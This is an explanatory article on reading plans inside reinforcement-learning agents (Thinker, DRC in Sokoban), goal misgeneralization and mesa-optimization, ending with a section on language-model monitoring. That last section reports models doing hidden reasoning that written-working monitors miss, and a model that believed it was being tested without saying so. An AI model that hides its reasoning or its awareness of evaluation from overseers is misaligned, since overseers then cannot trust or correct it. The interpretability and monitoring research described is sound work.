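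The plans would also not have revealed the fault during training. On every training level, an agent pursuing the coin and an agent pursuing the wall would both have imagined running right until they reached the coin. The engineers would have had to move the coin to see any difference in the plans, and the agent's behaviour would then have exposed the fault too. The advantage of the plan is that an observer can learn of the mistake before the agent makes it.

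The predicted values need particular caution. In the example, they explain the agent's choice correctly because the value network and the policy both favour the wall. In the original CoinRun experiment, however, the critic's values didn't match the actor's behaviour, and Thinker's policy doesn't have to follow the highest return either. An observer who took the values to show the agent's goal could therefore be wrong about both that goal and the agent's next move.

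If the world model had instead learned that touching the coin brings the reward of 10 wherever the coin is, the jump would have had a return of 0.97⁵ × 10, or about 8.59, and the agent might well have taken the coin. So explicit planning can sometimes correct a habit that training has left in the value network. Whether it does depends on what the world model learned about reward, and the training levels that misled the value network would have left the world model with the same two possible explanations.

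## Reading plans inside agents without an explicit world model

The 2024 prediction tests left open whether the hidden state of DRC, the puzzle-playing network with no separate world model, contains plans or just a convenient description of the board. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, by Thomas Bush, Chung, Usman Anwar, Adrià Garriga-Alonso and Krueger, shows that DRC forms plans in Sokoban and that people can read them.

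This helps Chung's safety argument because, if people can read hidden plans, engineers don't need to build a separate world model to make an agent open to inspection. It also weakens the argument because, if a network can learn to plan without being designed for it, the network that chooses Thinker's moves might plan internally, in addition to the rollouts that people watch. That is an inference, since Bush and colleagues did not examine Thinker. They did find signs of planning in a ResNet, a network with no memory from one step to the next, so planning doesn't seem to require DRC's special design. But Thinker played much worse when experimenters randomized its imaginary actions, which suggests that it depends heavily on its rollouts.

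### Finding a plan in the hidden state

Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms and evaluates plans, and these plans influence its actions, even without a separate world model.

Their DRC agent has three layers, and all three run three times before every move. Each run is called a tick. They trained the agent for 250 million transitions, ten times as many as DRC had in the 2024 tests. Each layer's hidden state is an 8-by-8 grid, the same size as the Sokoban board, with 32 numbers in each cell. The researchers expected the numbers in a cell to describe the matching square of the board.

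They then chose two concepts to look for. The first was whether the character will step onto a given square later in the level and, if so, from which direction. The second was whether the character will push a box off that square and, if so, in which direction. Each concept has five possible values per square: up, down, left, right and never. The correct values depend on what the agent goes on to do, so the researchers could fill them in only after an episode ended.

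The researchers looked for these concepts with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a concept from a network's activations. For each value k of the concept, a probe computes a score wₖ·g, where g is the list of 32 numbers at one square and wₖ is a list of 32 learned weights. It predicts the value with the highest score. With five values, the probe has only 160 weights, too few to work out a route by itself. The researchers trained the probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 more.

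Most squares have the value "never", so the researchers calculated an F1 score for each of the five values and averaged them. A probe that always predicted "never" would get a low average score.

By this measure, probes that read the hidden state far outperformed baseline probes that read the board itself. Hidden-state probes improved little when given a 3-by-3 patch instead of a single square, so the network does store information about each square at the corresponding position in the hidden state. The baseline was easy to beat, since a linear classifier limited to nine squares can't trace a route across a board. Still, the comparison shows that the network, rather than the probe, computed the plan.

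When the readings are drawn as arrows on the board, they usually form connected routes from boxes to targets, though an arrow is sometimes missing. The routes also change as the agent computes. In one example, the arrows first follow an obvious route that turns out to be blocked, then switch to a longer one. In another, the agent changes which target it will push a box to. When the researchers made the agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes, giving it 15 extra ticks of computation, the readings predicted its later behaviour more accurately. An observer who took the readings too early would therefore predict the agent's behaviour less accurately.

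The timing during training is also consistent with this. The researchers saved a copy of the agent after every million transitions for the first 50 million. Copies whose plans were easier to read also tended to benefit more from time to think, as measured by the number of additional levels they solved.

### Changing the plan to steer the agent

A readable route could still play no part in choosing moves. Bush and colleagues tested this by editing the hidden state. To make a square represent the value k, they added the probe's weights wₖ to the numbers at that square. This raises the probe's score for k by wₖ·wₖ, which is always positive, but it may not change the agent's behaviour.

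The researchers built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They wrote "never" onto squares along the short route and an arrow onto the start of the long one, and counted a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The long route made the character walk further in one set of levels and push a box further in the other. As a control, they added random lists of weights of similar size.

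| Layer edited | Character takes the long route | Same, with random weights | Box takes the long route | Same, with random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results are strong, particularly in the third layer. But random edits also succeeded surprisingly often, and their success varied widely from one random list to another, perhaps because almost any disturbance on the short route can make the agent avoid it. This makes the box result in the first layer the least convincing. Each set of 200 levels also came from only 25 designs, which the researchers rotated and reflected, and every design offered a ready alternative route. Steering an agent towards something it would never otherwise consider may be harder.

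### Searching from both ends

The arrows tend to appear next to boxes and next to targets, then grow towards each other. Bush and colleagues compare this to bidirectional search, a standard method that works forward from the start and backward from the goal until the two searches meet. Suppose a box has to move ten squares, with three possible directions at each step. A forward search might have to check 3¹⁰ = 59,049 routes, while two searches of five squares each would check 2 × 3⁵ = 486. DRC extends arrows all over the board at once and for several boxes together, rather than going through routes one at a time, so the researchers call the search parallelized.

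Their evidence for the search method came from looking at examples. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced the method to the weights of a separately trained DRC network of the same design. They work at the research organization FAR.AI, as does Garriga-Alonso, who co-authored both papers.

Each of the 32 numbers per cell, taken across the whole board, forms a map called a channel. The FAR.AI team inspected all 96 channels in the three layers and found that 59 of them represent future movement. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high number on a square means a box there will go right. An observer can read the plan directly from these path channels, without a probe.

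The network builds the maps with kernels, small grids of weights that it applies in the same way at every square. Some kernels detect boxes and targets and place the first arrows beside them. Plan extension kernels then copy an arrow to the next square, forward from a box or backward from a target. The kernels for turning corners are weaker, so a route normally runs straight until something stops it. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which the extension kernels carry back along a failed route. This erases the last few steps of the route and allows another to form.

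When two routes compete for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. In a level where down-then-right and right-then-down were equally good, one route suppressed the other within about two steps. After the researchers removed the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active.

They also tested whether the path channels matter for play. Preventing these channels from carrying information from one step to the next lowered the solve rate by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, compared with 41.3% for 37 randomly chosen path channels. When they multiplied the extension kernels by 1.4, an agent trained only on 10-by-10 boards solved a 40-by-40 level.

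Researchers can also learn something about the agent's goal from its weights. Training subtracts 0.1 from the reward for every step, but the path channels don't record a route's length. The agent usually picks the shorter route only because shorter routes connect first, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer of two. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that DRC is a mesa-optimizer, a learned system that pursues a goal through internal reasoning, and that its goal differs harmlessly from its reward. This conclusion depends on the debatable choice to treat the path channels as a kind of value estimate. Even so, the mechanism lacks the reward's penalty for length, and an observer who saw only the chosen routes would have had little chance of noticing this.

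### Pictures compared with probes

Probes can be added to an existing agent and take much less computation than an explicit world model. Thinker needs a world model and 20 steps of computation for every real move. DRC's plans also reach further ahead. Its long-term path channels still predicted movements more than ten steps away, while Thinker's rollouts stop after five.

The main weakness of probes is that somebody has to choose the concepts in advance. This is fairly easy in Sokoban, where almost everything that matters is a movement from one square of a grid to the next. For a self-driving car, engineers might train a probe for "will turn left" and never think of one for "will pass too close to a cyclist". A predicted picture could show the cyclist even if nobody had thought to look for one, as long as the world model draws it. And if a probe finds nothing, the agent may have no such plan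 or may store it in a form that the probe can't read. Inspecting every channel reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since the FAR.AI team could not interpret 21 of the 96 channels.

Probes can also read the wrong numbers. Taufeeque and colleagues edited the network at 10,000 moments of play to make it take a different action. Editing the box-movement channels worked 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% for edits based on probes. For the agent-movement channels, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. The researchers think this is because probes also give weight to channels that merely happen to vary with the plan. The 20.7% is far below Bush's success rates of over 90%, but the tests were different. Agent-movement channels affect play only when the character isn't pushing a box. Bush's levels had the character walk a long way to reach the boxes, while Taufeeque's sample included moments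 when it was already pushing one.

Arrows on a board also don't show the order of events. Bush's probes indicate which way a box will next leave a square, but not when, or which box will move first. The FAR.AI channels give a rough idea of timing, because some mainly cover the next ten steps and others the period after that. A rollout shows events in sequence, so a passenger could see that the car will cross a junction while the light is red, rather than only that it will cross.

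The evidence for the hidden plans is better in one respect, though. When Bush and colleagues changed DRC's plan, the agent took the new route, whereas Chung and colleagues never tested whether altering Thinker's pictures changes its moves. Engineers could combine the two methods by probing the network that chooses Thinker's moves and comparing any plans they find with Thinker's rollouts. If the two often disagreed, engineers would have reason to suspect that Thinker does some planning that its pictures don't show.

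Both studies concern small networks and mostly one game. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning when a DRC agent played Mini PacMan, but they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

### From puzzle agents to language models

Bush and colleagues compare how DRC changes its plans to how DeepSeek-R1, a language model trained with reinforcement learning, corrects itself while reasoning. The comparison is loose, because DRC's plans are patterns of activation and R1's corrections are text. Chung's own work on language models had a purpose other than inspection, although such text might seem to make them easier to inspect than Thinker.

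In *Thinker: Learning to Think Fast and Slow* (2025), Chung, Wenyu Du and Jie Fu tried to make language models reason more efficiently. Ordinary training rewards a model's whole response, including any futile detours, if the final answer is right. Their method splits each mathematics question into four stages and rewards each one separately. The model first gives a quick answer of at most 1,000 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then has up to 6,000 tokens to check that answer. If the answer was wrong, the model gets another 6,000 to find a better one. If the second answer is right, the model writes a short summary of the steps, so that it learns to find such solutions quickly.

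The reward for checking discourages the model from always giving the same verdict. If a fraction p of the quick answers is right, the model earns 1 − p for accepting a right answer and p for rejecting a wrong one. A model that always accepts or always rejects therefore earns p(1 − p) on average, half as much as a model that judges every answer correctly.

The researchers trained two models with 1.5 billion parameters each and compared them with the same models after ordinary training. Average accuracy on eight sets of test questions rose from 24.9% to 27.9% for Qwen2.5-1.5B, and from 45.9% to 49.8% for a version that had already learned from R1's reasoning. Qwen2.5-1.5B's quick answers alone scored 26.8%. The gains were useful but modest, and the researchers lacked the computing power to try larger models.

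Like the original Thinker, this method adds intermediate steps to the task an agent has to solve. But the language model has no separate world model and produces no predicted states for people to check. The paper presents the method as a way to improve accuracy and efficiency and makes no safety claim. The rewards would also be a poor basis for one, because they depend on whether the summary reaches the same answer as the longer reasoning and resembles a plausible quick response, not on whether it describes how the model actually found the answer.

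Written reasoning is still useful for monitoring current models, but it is becoming less complete. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the findings, GPT-6 Astra solved problems without written working that would take a strong mathematics competitor about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about six. The institute still considers monitoring useful, especially when a harmful act would require long reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes a similar change in Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 and sees it as a reason to inspect activations directly. One method, from Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) in *Natural Language Autoencoders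 Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trains one model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, this revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so, and other methods supported the finding. However, the training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions, so investigators need to confirm what a description suggests before relying on it.
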